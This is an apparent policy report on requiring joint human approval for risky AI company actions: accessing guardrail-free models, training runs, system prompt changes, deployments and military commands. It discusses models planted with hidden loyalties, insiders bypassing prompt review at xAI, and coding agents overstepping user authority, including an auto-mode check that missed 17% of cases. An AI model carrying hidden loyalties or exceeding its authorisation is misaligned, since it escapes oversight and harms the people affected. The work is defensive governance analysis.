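As an alternative to the joint permission described earlier, Davidson and colleagues suggest that staff could use the guardrail-free models that evaluators need only through an interface that logs and monitors what they ask. It would be better to require both. Requiring permission from two colleagues keeps most people out, but it doesn't reveal what the approved user does next. Logging shows what she asked, though perhaps only after she has got her answer. RAND's level 3 also rules out, for sufficiently capable models, any separate interface that escapes the usual restrictions or monitoring. Evaluators could hardly work with every restriction in place, but the company can remove the model's refusals for them and keep the monitoring.

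A developer cannot completely avoid training guardrail-free models, because developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, after it has acquired most of its abilities. Before then, the model has the knowledge but no refusals, and the company normally saves copies in case the run crashes. Someone with access to those copies doesn't need to remove any guardrails. These copies should be behind the same gate as guardrail-free models made for evaluation, even though nobody made them for use.

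### Separate teams, code review and fingerprints

Separation of duties, described earlier, makes hidden loyalties harder to plant. Davidson and colleagues argue that different human teams should keep control of the different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. Otherwise, duties could look separate when they aren't. If one AI agent writes the data, another trains the model and a third checks it, but all three take orders from the chief executive, then one person controls every stage.

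Compartmentalization can make joint approval less effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting a company's research secrets. They want fewer people to have complete knowledge, since a secret can leak in a conversation that no gate controls. But a hidden loyalty may be visible only to someone who can compare the specification with the data and the code, so it may go unrecognised if nobody is allowed to see all three. The company needs at least a few reviewers, answerable to different people, who have access to all the compartments.

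Davidson and colleagues argue that several people should review all development code, because a sophisticated loyalty, one that is both robust and hard to detect, may need very specific code that reviewers could find. The argument is weaker for a crude loyalty, which someone might be able to train with ordinary code and a few thousand carefully chosen examples, so reviewers should check the training data as carefully as the code.

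Fingerprints of the weights reveal changes made after training. Davidson and colleagues propose taking one as soon as training ends, saving it in several safe places and regularly checking that it still matches the weights in use. If an administrator alters the model, the next check will fail.

Different people should control the safe places, because an administrator who controls all of them can alter the model and then replace every stored fingerprint. The check must also examine the weights that the servers are actually running. Otherwise, the administrator can leave an untouched copy for the checking program to find. The draft SL5 Standard could help here because it requires AI chips to prove cryptographically to a remote party what software and settings they are running.

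A fingerprint only shows that the weights have not changed since someone took it, so it will still match if the loyalty was already there. It also can't distinguish sabotage from an approved update, since both produce a mismatch. Each approved update therefore needs a new fingerprint, and the natural time to record it is when two people approve the model's promotion. Their approval would then apply to one exact set of weights, and the servers could reject any other.

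### Starting and continuing a large training run

Large training runs are much easier to gate than fine-tuning because a company starts so few of them. They are also so expensive that a review would add little to the total cost. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A $1 million review would add about half a percent to the cost of training Gemini Ultra.

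At the start of a training run, approvers can examine the specification, the code, the data sources and the list of people who will have access to the unfinished model. They can also check who is allowed to change any of these during the run. They cannot yet examine the model, and nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, so approval to start the run should not count as approval to finish it, let alone to use the result.

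To deal with this, the company can make the approval expire when training has used a set amount of computing or the model reaches a set score in tests of dangerous abilities. To continue, the team would have to present a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that the next stage is acceptably safe. Industries such as nuclear power already use safety cases. Unlike a list of passed tests, a safety case requires the team to explain why the tests would have revealed the danger, and an approver can challenge that explanation.

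For the threats discussed here, the argument would have to cover people as well as the model. A team might show convincingly that its model does not deceive users but fail to address the executives who can use it without monitoring. An approver should ask what the most senior person with access could do with the model now, and who would find out.

If a $200 million training run lasts 90 days and the hardware sits idle during a review, each day of waiting costs about $2.2 million. Approvers will feel pressure to decide quickly, and a project leader who wants a quick signature can remind them of the cost. The company could reduce this pressure by starting the review a week or two before the approval expires. It could also let training continue for a short, fixed period while locking everyone out of the newest version of the model. Letting training continue is riskier, because the model keeps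 improving during the review and the lock may fail.

The gate needs to be enforced on the computers themselves, because the project leader could ignore a written rule. Large training runs need thousands of chips at once, and software normally decides which job gets them. That software could refuse any job above a certain size unless it has the required signatures, and stop the job when they expire. Anyone who can change the size limit or reassign the chips would then belong on the list of people who can change the gate.

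If all the approvers come from the company, they have a reason to say yes, because stopping a run may give a competitor the lead and reduce the value of their own shares. They would have this bias even under a good chief executive. An outside approver with access to the evidence and no stake in the launch would be more likely to let the approval lapse when the safety case is poor.

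## What should be gated in system prompts, deployment and single commands?

A training run takes weeks or months, so approvers have time to examine evidence. A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour for millions of people within minutes, and writing one takes little technical skill. An insider can therefore change what a model tells the public much more easily through the prompt than through training. In 2025 xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, had to explain three sudden changes in the behaviour of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X.

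### Three changes to Grok

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI withdrew the instruction, and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation. According to The Decoder, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee. If xAI's account is right, one person could change Grok's instructions without anyone else's approval.

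Early on May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. It already had a review process for prompt changes, but the process "was circumvented in this incident", according to the company statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

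A fairly simple technical remedy for the May incident is to have the servers refuse to load any system prompt that lacks two valid signatures. An employee would then gain nothing by skipping the review.

In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that feeds instructions to the chatbot. The update ran for 16 hours and brought back old instructions, including that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The underlying model had not changed. xAI said it had removed the old code and reworked the system.

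xAI did not call the July update unauthorized. Two reviewers might well have approved it, because they might have seen only a change to a program and not the instructions that the program would add to each conversation.

All three explanations come from xAI, and outsiders can do little to check them. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what happened to the staff involved in May. The company did not name them either, so the public cannot tell whether anyone told them to make the change. Mandatory review would not stop an owner who wanted a chatbot to promote his opinions, because he could have employees write, review and release the new prompt while following all the rules. Publishing the prompts is more useful against an owner, because users and journalists can read the instruction, provided the servers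 use the published text.

### What counts as a prompt change?

A rule that covered only the system prompt file might have missed the July update, and people can steer a model in several other ways without editing that file. A chatbot that searches the web bases its answers on the pages it retrieves, so whoever sets the ranking rule can favour one party's newspapers. Giving an agent a new tool lets it do things it could previously only describe. Someone can also change the threshold at which a filter blocks requests, or which model answers which customers.

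It is better to define a prompt change by its effect than by the file it is in. Two people should approve any change that could alter how the model treats many people who did not ask for it. A user who tells the chatbot to answer in French affects only her own conversation, so she needs nobody's approval. A change aimed at a few important people should also need approval, because an instruction that applied only to a parliament's accounts might reach a few hundred people and still influence a vote.

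Two people can approve the list of sources, the rule that ranks them and the tools the model may use. The company can then let the model retrieve web pages freely within those limits, since nobody can approve every page.

The approvers should see the complete instructions as the model receives them, after every program has added its part. They should also see who will receive the new version and how the model answers a fixed set of questions before and after the change, including questions about elections and the company's owner. The answers can reveal problems that approvers would miss by reading the text alone. For example, an instruction to reflect the tone of a post looks harmless until someone tries it on an extremist's post.

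Davidson and colleagues warn that people who control a model could instruct it to mislead the public for their own benefit. The researchers would bar a model's specification from including any provision for influencing people without their knowledge, and would let everyone read the specification of any model they deal with. Approvers can apply the same standard to a prompt by refusing any instruction the company would be unwilling to show the people it affects.

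Releasing a change gradually limits the damage when approvers make a mistake. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day. A bad prompt that runs for 16 hours affects about 6.7 million answers. If the company first tries the prompt on 1% of conversations and catches the problem within an hour, the prompt affects about 4,200 answers.

Prompts are short, so reviewing a change to one takes little time. If a company makes 20 changes a week and two people spend half an hour each on every change, the reviews take 20 hours of staff time a week. One person should be able to restore the last approved version without waiting, since two people have already accepted it.

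### Which kinds of deployment need approval?

Deployment can mean internal use, a limited release to chosen customers, a public release, or the later widening of a limited release. A company should seek separate approval for each.

A company can easily start using a model internally without anyone deciding to. A researcher might find that the newest unfinished model writes better code and tell her colleagues, and within a week half the company relies on it. The company therefore needs to define when internal use starts, such as the first time anyone uses the model for work other than testing it. If a model will help develop later AI, Davidson and colleagues want external evaluators to examine it before internal use, in case it is too dangerous to use at all.

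With a limited release, approvers mainly have to judge who gets access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 so that people could study the effects of each version, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence institute RUSI. Anthropic at first gave Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies. In June 2026 it added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

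An addition of that size needs its own approval, because the people who approved the original partners had no chance to judge the new ones. Suppose each partner independently has a 1% chance per year of misusing its access or letting someone steal it. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is then about 11% with 12 partners and about 80% with 162.

In a general release, the approvers cannot judge each user, so they have to judge the model and its guardrails. If they judge badly, a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it.

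Blocking a model's release can leave the company's leaders with exclusive access to it, which is one of the routes to a coup described earlier. Davidson and colleagues would usually share strategic abilities, such as forecasting and political planning, with the public. Hacking abilities would go first to people who secure critical systems. Military abilities would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee them.

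Approvers should therefore review decisions to withhold a model as well as decisions to release one. If executives have used a powerful model for three months and outsiders still have no access, the executives could be required to justify this to people they do not control. When a company keeps powerful general-purpose abilities private, Davidson and colleagues want the board, many employees, auditors and people from several political parties to get the same level of access as the company's executives and the head of state.

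### A veto that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. On paper, neither company could deploy a model above a certain level of capability without the board's approval. But in June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without that approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

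Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it approved them later. The published accounts do not show that the tests harmed anyone, but Microsoft was able to run the model before the board had agreed.

A board in this position needs control over something the company cannot deploy without. For example, the servers could block customers' access to a model until representatives of both companies had signed the release. Small trials would need signatures too, since a company can call almost any early release a trial. Even then, both companies earn money from a launch, so a joint board restrains one company acting alone much better than it restrains two companies that want the same thing.

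### Government approval of access in 2026

The US government's part in these decisions grew quickly in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, in collaboration with other officials. Developers work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Tech Policy Press reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the government's role under the framework was legally consultation.

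Ten days later the commerce secretary used a different power, one that did not require Anthropic's consent. He ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for general use, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

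OpenAI instead received a request from the White House to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and it decided to release the model in stages, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports. This request is better described as pressure. OpenAI could in principle have declined, but it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor.

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed explicit government approval for the lists of partners who could use their restricted cyber models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays both accounts and sides with CNBC's sources. If the sources are right, the company and the White House can each veto a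 partner's access, although no law requires the White House's approval.

The public has had little chance to settle the question. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the arrangement was a "de facto" licensing system and that it was still unknown which models it covered.

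A government veto can restrain a company executive who wants to give a dangerous model to his friends. It also lets the president's staff favour companies that please him, which outsiders cannot easily detect if the criteria are secret. Forethought points out that parts of the government may get the models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. During that period the government would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, although how much this helped a power-seeker would depend on who in government could use the models and for what.

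The government's technical advice may not be independent either. Two former officials said the White House had asked staff at the centre that tests AI models for the Commerce Department to report informally to the White House, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some people defend the change, arguing that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. That would help it test more models, but its staff would also find it harder to contradict the White House.

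RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. Officials can still misuse such written powers, but a company or a court can compare what they did with what the law allows. RUSI would also ask who sets the tiers in any system of tiered access, what published criteria they use, and what recourse excluded parties have. Partners whom the White House rejects have no obvious answer to any of these questions.

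### What the White House Accord asks of boards and auditors

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it. An independent committee of the board of directors must "oversee and receive reports from" the people who do this work (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The committee must also make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

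These terms don't require the auditor or the committee to consent before a company releases a model, so the Accord provides for oversight, which is weaker than joint approval. A committee might use its duty to have problems fixed as a reason to delay a launch, but whether management had to obey would depend on the company's own rules. The Accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

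The government also does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can choose its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027.

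The subjects listed in the Accord matter as much as the lack of a veto when the danger is a power-seeking executive. The Accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into other systems, but not misuse by a company's own leaders. The committee's independence is also uncertain in a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore replace the directors.

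### Why a few commands need their own gate

People who approve a deployment judge what a model will probably do in ordinary use. They cannot foresee every order someone will give it. A bank's directors may sensibly approve an agent that makes payments, but their approval does not settle whether the agent should send $40 million to a new foreign account on a Friday evening.

The gate works best on the tool that carries out the action. A user can phrase an order in many ways, and the agent may break it down into steps the user never mentioned, so software that scans text for dangerous orders will miss many of them. A payment system, for example, receives the amount and the recipient however the user phrased the request. It can hold any payment above a limit until a second person approves it, and the agent should have no other way to move money.

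The second person should see both the user's original words and the exact action the agent is about to take. An order to "tidy up the backups" might be reasonable, but if the agent has interpreted it as deleting every copy of the company's audit records, the second person needs to see the list of files it would delete.

Some orders require no outside tool, because the harm lies in the model's own work. Davidson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to assist with AI research that has both good and bad uses, such as removing guardrails for a safety test, unless several people have explicitly signed off. They would also require more signatures for projects that use a lot of computing power, since these could more easily produce a powerful model with no guardrails or with a secret loyalty. The model would need a reliable way to check the signatures, because otherwise an executive could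 just type that his colleagues had agreed.

### Who commands military AI?

An order to an army of autonomous weapons may be the clearest case for a separate gate. The two arrangements from Davidson and colleagues mentioned earlier, which they call preliminary, would work quite differently.

Keeping the normal hierarchy caps the force under each person's direct command, because each junior officer controls only a small group of weapons. Forethought also suggests such a cap. Joint approval lets a large group of weapons act together, and larger changes of strategy require more approvers.

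Suppose a country has 10,000 armed drones and a general needs 2,000 of them to seize the capital. If each officer can control at most 100, he needs 20 officers to obey him. If any three of five commanders can jointly direct the whole force, he needs three signatures, or two others if he is one of the five. The cap gives many more people a chance to refuse, though the general can choose the 20 most obedient officers out of 100. It also slows a legitimate defence, because the officers have to coordinate 100 groups. A country could combine the two methods by letting officers control small groups in ordinary operations and requiring joint approval before anyone merges them.

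Both methods fail if someone can change the drones' instructions centrally. An administrator who can send every drone a new system prompt naming the general as its only commander does not need the officers or the five commanders. Such an update therefore needs a gate at least as strong as the one on the largest order. The cap also fails if the officers hand their authority to AI assistants that pass on every order automatically.

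Adding a court veto gives less protection than requiring a judge's consent, because under a veto the order goes ahead if the judge is asleep, misinformed or too slow. Requiring consent would be impractical in a battle, but it is more practical for orders to use autonomous weapons inside the country, where the legal questions are serious and there will often be time to ask. Davidson and colleagues also raise, more speculatively, an outright ban on autonomous weapons firing on the country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with an insurrection. If the ban were built into the weapons, even a unanimous group of commanders could not order them to fire on citizens.

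They also want a remote off-switch that works even if the AI does not behave as intended. A conspirator could use the switch to disable the forces that would have resisted him, so letting one person use it alone is riskier than it seems. A safer design would let one officer shut down the group under his command but require several people to shut down the whole army.

### What the nuclear two-person rule leaves out

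People often treat the two-person rule in American nuclear forces as the model for joint approval. In a missile launch centre, two officers check that an order is authentic and turn their keys together, and normally a crew in a second centre must act as well. An officer who is angry, deranged or working for an enemy therefore cannot launch a missile alone.

The rule applies to the crews who carry out an order to use nuclear weapons. The president alone decides whether to give that order. He may consult advisers, but neither the defence secretary nor Congress has to agree. Officers may refuse a clearly unlawful order, though they have very little time to judge whether it is lawful, and the president could try to replace them.

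A government that copied this rule for military AI would guard against a rogue operator but leave the head of state free to act alone. It might even remove an existing protection, because autonomous weapons have no crews who could refuse an order. The second consent therefore has to apply to the decision itself.

The main argument for giving the president sole authority is speed. A long-range missile can arrive in about half an hour, and a president who waited for a committee might lose the chance to respond. Defence against incoming drones may be just as urgent, and governments may want to authorize it in advance. But an order for armed robots to surround a parliament or patrol a city can usually wait an hour while several people consider it. If it cannot, the government can send human police or soldiers, who can refuse.

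The table sets out the gates that follow for all five kinds of action.

| Action | What to gate | Who should approve | What the approvers must see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | Programs that can read them, direct access by staff, new copies and exports | Two qualified people from different teams; for copies and exports, also someone management cannot dismiss | The exact program, the destination, the number of copies and the end date | A forgotten backup or another route outside the gate |
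| Fine-tuning | Runs on the most capable models that could remove guardrails; promotion of any fine-tuned model to wider use | Two technical reviewers from outside the team, answerable to different people | The training data, the code, the finished model's test results and its intended users | Reviewers may miss a hidden loyalty, and someone may use a model before promotion |
| Changing system prompts | Any change to instructions, tools, sources or settings that affects many users or targets important ones | An engineer and a reviewer from another team; for political subjects or the company's leaders, someone independent of them | The full text the model receives, who receives it, and answers before and after | Harmless-looking words can have unexpected effects, and an owner can pressure the reviewers |
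| Deploying | The start of internal use, each release, each widening, and long periods of exclusive use | Company officials and an outside body that neither the chief executive nor the president can dismiss | The safety case, test results, who gets access and who does not | A company that holds the model may be able to run it without approval |
| Giving single high-impact commands | Large or irreversible actions, at the tool that carries them out | Two people with authority over the matter; for military force, several commanders and, for use at home, a judge | The original order, the exact action, its target and its limits | Urgency leaves little time for review, and a central software update may bypass the gate |

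## How large should one approval be?

Suppose a company requires two people to approve any use of a model without guardrails. It must still decide on the unit of approval, meaning what a single approval covers. This could be one question to the model, an afternoon of questions, or everything the evaluation team does this year. If the company chooses the unit badly, even honest and independent approvers can let through something they would have refused.

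### Six limits on an approval

An approval can limit six things: its object, content, quantity, duration and purpose, and who may use it. The object is what the requester may act on, such as one version of a model. The content is exactly what she may do with it, down to the wording of a command or the amount of a payment. Leaving out one limit can make the others much less useful. For example, an approval that specifies the model, the purpose and the user but has no end date will still work after she has moved to another job.

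Suppose a researcher wants to test whether the newest model, with its guardrails removed, could help someone break into a bank. She could ask for narrow, intermediate or broad approval.

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of the model | One version of the model | Any of the company's models |
| Content | The 200 questions in an attached file | Questions about attacking a mock bank network, asked through a logged interface | Whatever the work requires |
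| Quantity | Each question once | Up to 5,000 questions | No limit |
| Duration | Today | Two weeks | Until someone withdraws it |
| Purpose | The bank test | The bank test | Safety research |
| Who may use it | The researcher | The researcher and two named colleagues | The evaluation team |

With the narrow form, the approvers can read all 200 questions, and she can't ask anything else. They still don't know what she will do with the answers, or what she asked last week under other approvals. She can't follow up on a surprising answer without filing another request, so a serious evaluation might need dozens.

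The middle form gives her room to work but doesn't fix the wording of the questions. She could hide 50 questions for her own use among the 5,000, and the approvers would learn about them only from the log, after the model had answered.

The broad form covers models the company hasn't built yet and anyone who joins the evaluation team, including a chief executive who adds himself to it. If he asks a model how to take control of the government, he can call it safety research, because evaluators ask such questions too.

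Software can enforce most of these limits by checking the model version, the question file, the count, the date and the user's identity. It can't reliably check the purpose, because the same question may serve a test or a plot. The company should still record the purpose, so that someone who reads the log later can compare the stated purpose with what the user did.

An end date is probably the easiest limit to add to a broad approval. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) suggested that AI agents could periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorizes them. The aim was to prevent accidents from agents that run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended, but an end date also limits how long a person can keep using an approval after she stops deserving trust.

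If the approvers leave the limits vague, somebody has to guess what they meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in an automated check that blocks the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from taking dangerous actions the user has not authorized. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An approver who writes "fine, go ahead with the evaluation" creates the same ambiguity for the people carrying it out.

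### What small and large approvals hide

Suppose an engineer asks to change one line in a settings file. An approver can check the whole line and still not know why she wants it changed. If she instead asks to move the whole evaluation system to new servers, he can see the reason for that line, but the request contains 900 other lines, and he will not read them all.

The best size for an approval depends on the threat. Small approvals show exactly what is being approved, which helps an approver looking for one malicious instruction, but there are many of them and they hide the overall purpose. An approver worried that an executive is collecting powers nobody else can check needs a larger approval, which shows the combined effect of the changes but hides the details.

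Code reviewers complain that changes are too large and that there are too many of them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and 2,590 usable survey responses. Among those who answered the question about size, 47% said that at least half the time they had to review a change that was too large. Keeping up with the number of changes was harder than before AI-assisted coding for 56% and easier for 22%. Reducing one problem can worsen the other, because splitting large changes gives reviewers more requests and combining small ones gives them larger requests.

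### A model with four hours of attention

A simple model with invented numbers shows why changing the size of requests doesn't get around this. Suppose two approvers work together and have 240 minutes a day for requests. If they spend m minutes on a harmful one, they catch it with probability

1 − e^(−m/5)

They catch about 63% of harmful requests after five minutes, and each further five minutes catches 63% of those they have missed so far.

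| Requests per day | Minutes for each | Chance of catching a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 91% |
| 69 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 480 | 0.5 | 10% |

To give all 480 requests twelve minutes each, the company would need 24 such pairs of approvers.

Suppose the company bundles the 480 requests into 20 packages of 24 instead. The approvers now sign fewer times and have twelve minutes for each package, but they still have only half a minute for each item. If the harmful item looks like the others until someone reads it closely, they still catch it about 10% of the time.

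Bundling does help when the harm is visible in the package as a whole. For example, one person might make 24 requests for access to backup systems. Each might be reasonable, but together they would give him control of every copy of the company's records. If the approvers spend the full twelve minutes on what the package would achieve, they catch this 91% of the time. This works only if someone has put the related requests in the same package.

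But they have only twelve minutes to check both the package as a whole and its individual items. If they spend six minutes on each, they catch 70% of the harms that show in the whole package and only 5% of those hidden in a single item.

The company could also send only some requests to the approvers. If it picks 20 of the 480 at random, the approvers catch 91% of the harmful requests they see but less than 4% of all harmful requests, which is worse than reviewing all 480 in a hurry. Picking the 20 riskiest works much better if the company ranks the requests well. A dishonest requester will try to make her request look routine, so the ranking should depend on things she can't easily disguise, such as which model she wants to use and where its output will go.

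The real figures would vary a lot. An approver may need seconds to notice a request to email the weights to a competitor, but days to find a hidden flaw in a training program. The model also leaves out some benefits of bundling, such as reading the shared background once instead of 24 times. On the other side, it leaves out fatigue, which probably makes an approver's last half-minute less useful than his first.

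A company whose approvers have limited attention should therefore reduce the number of decisions they make, while still requiring a specific approval for each of the most dangerous steps. The researcher's bank test could have one approval in the middle form, with software enforcing the limits on time, people and quantity. Copying the model or connecting it to the internet would need a further approval for that exact step. The approvers would then make perhaps three decisions in two weeks and have time to think about each one.

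### What approvers do under load

Some of the best data on how people approve many small requests comes from AI coding agents, which may ask their users for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these individual requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

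Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment set up for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

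This is fairly strong evidence that people stop reading when requests keep coming, although the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not protecting their own code. Two colleagues deciding whether to copy a model's weights would probably do better than a tester in the middle of another task. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing most of these requests with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

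The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about larger units, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a dangerous plan. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, and the company's figures don't separate those rejections from ones made for safety reasons.

People describe their own habits more favourably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (81.3%) were more willing to grant access when its scope had clear limits. That preference is sensible, but a dishonest requester can exploit it by making each request look small.

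Too many small requests can also lead people to approve very large ones. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much in practice. Having people write their own rules may not solve this problem. Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that such rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than asking every time.

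Code review is closer to joint approval, because a second person has to judge a colleague's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief wanted AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. It covers 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

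The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This fits well with the idea that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention. When their work doubled, they did about as much careful reading as before and approved the rest without it.

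Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, and none of them would reveal a change designed to look normal. A company could take the results as a reason to drop second reviewers for ordinary code. Doing the same for a change that might give a model a hidden loyalty would be much riskier, because people may have no reason to undo it until the loyalty matters.

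Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code on GitHub, where programmers share and review software. It found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, both before and after coding agents became common. Among the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. People generally reviewed less as the signs of automation increased.

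Reviews can fail for lack of time, but also because a distant reviewer may not know enough to judge a change. A 2019 survey by DORA, a software delivery research programme that now belongs to Google, found that organisations with formal approval by people outside the team were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites this finding against boards that approve changes. DORA also found no evidence that formal outside approval reduced the share of changes that failed.

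These results bear less on seizures of power than they might seem to. DORA measures performance partly by how quickly and how often an organisation releases software, so an approval that takes a week lowers the score almost by definition. Organisations may also add approvals because their systems are unreliable. And DORA counted ordinary failures, which a close colleague is well placed to prevent, though less well placed to refuse their own chief executive. The survey gives good reason not to send routine changes to a distant board, but little guidance on whether an outsider should help decide who gets a model without guardrails.

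### Tying a yes to exact content

Even an approver with plenty of time can approve the wrong thing if the request doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the request for approval gave the user too little information, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. Someone who approves a command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains, and the command looks the same whether that code installs a program or erases a disk.

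The signed fingerprint described earlier stops anyone from swapping the script after approval, but it must also cover everything the script uses, including its settings and data. If the script downloads another file when it runs, whoever controls that file can change what the script does without changing anything the approvers signed. The company can have the approvers sign that file too, or forbid downloads.

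Edits made to a request after approval are harder to handle. SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software from tampering as people write and build it, has a strict rule for them. Its two-party review requires two trusted people to agree to the final version of a change before it enters the protected code. If the author changes anything after the review, someone must review the new changes too.

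This rule stops an engineer from getting two signatures on a harmless draft and adding the harmful part later, but it also sends her back to her reviewers when she corrects a spelling mistake. The reviewers can work faster if the system highlights what has changed since their last approval, as long as they can still see the rest of the draft. The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, so exempting small edits, as companies will be tempted to do, is risky. Changing a single digit, for example, can cut the number of required approvers from 3 to 2.

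A signature also can't help if the approvers see something different from what they sign. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange that required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had tampered with an outside supplier's website that displayed the transaction, so the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own accounts. They were actually approving a change that gave the thieves control of the sending account. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

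The signatures were genuine and covered the exact instruction the system carried out. Another signer looking at the same screen would probably have made the same mistake.

An AI company could suffer the same kind of failure from inside. An executive who controls the software that displays requests could make it describe the export of a model as a routine backup. At least one approver should therefore check the request on a separate device, using software that a different team maintains and that works out the effect from the instruction itself. The device should say in ordinary words that the request will export the model, because few people can tell what they are allowing by comparing two fingerprints made of letters and numbers.

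### Tools that do one thing

Some requests are hard to judge because they ask for a tool that can do almost anything. Suppose an engineer needs to restart a stuck program on a server that holds model weights. If she asks for an open session, where she can type any command, the approver has to guess what she will type. If she can instead ask for a tool that only restarts programs, the approver only has to check the program's name, and she can't use the approval to copy the weights.

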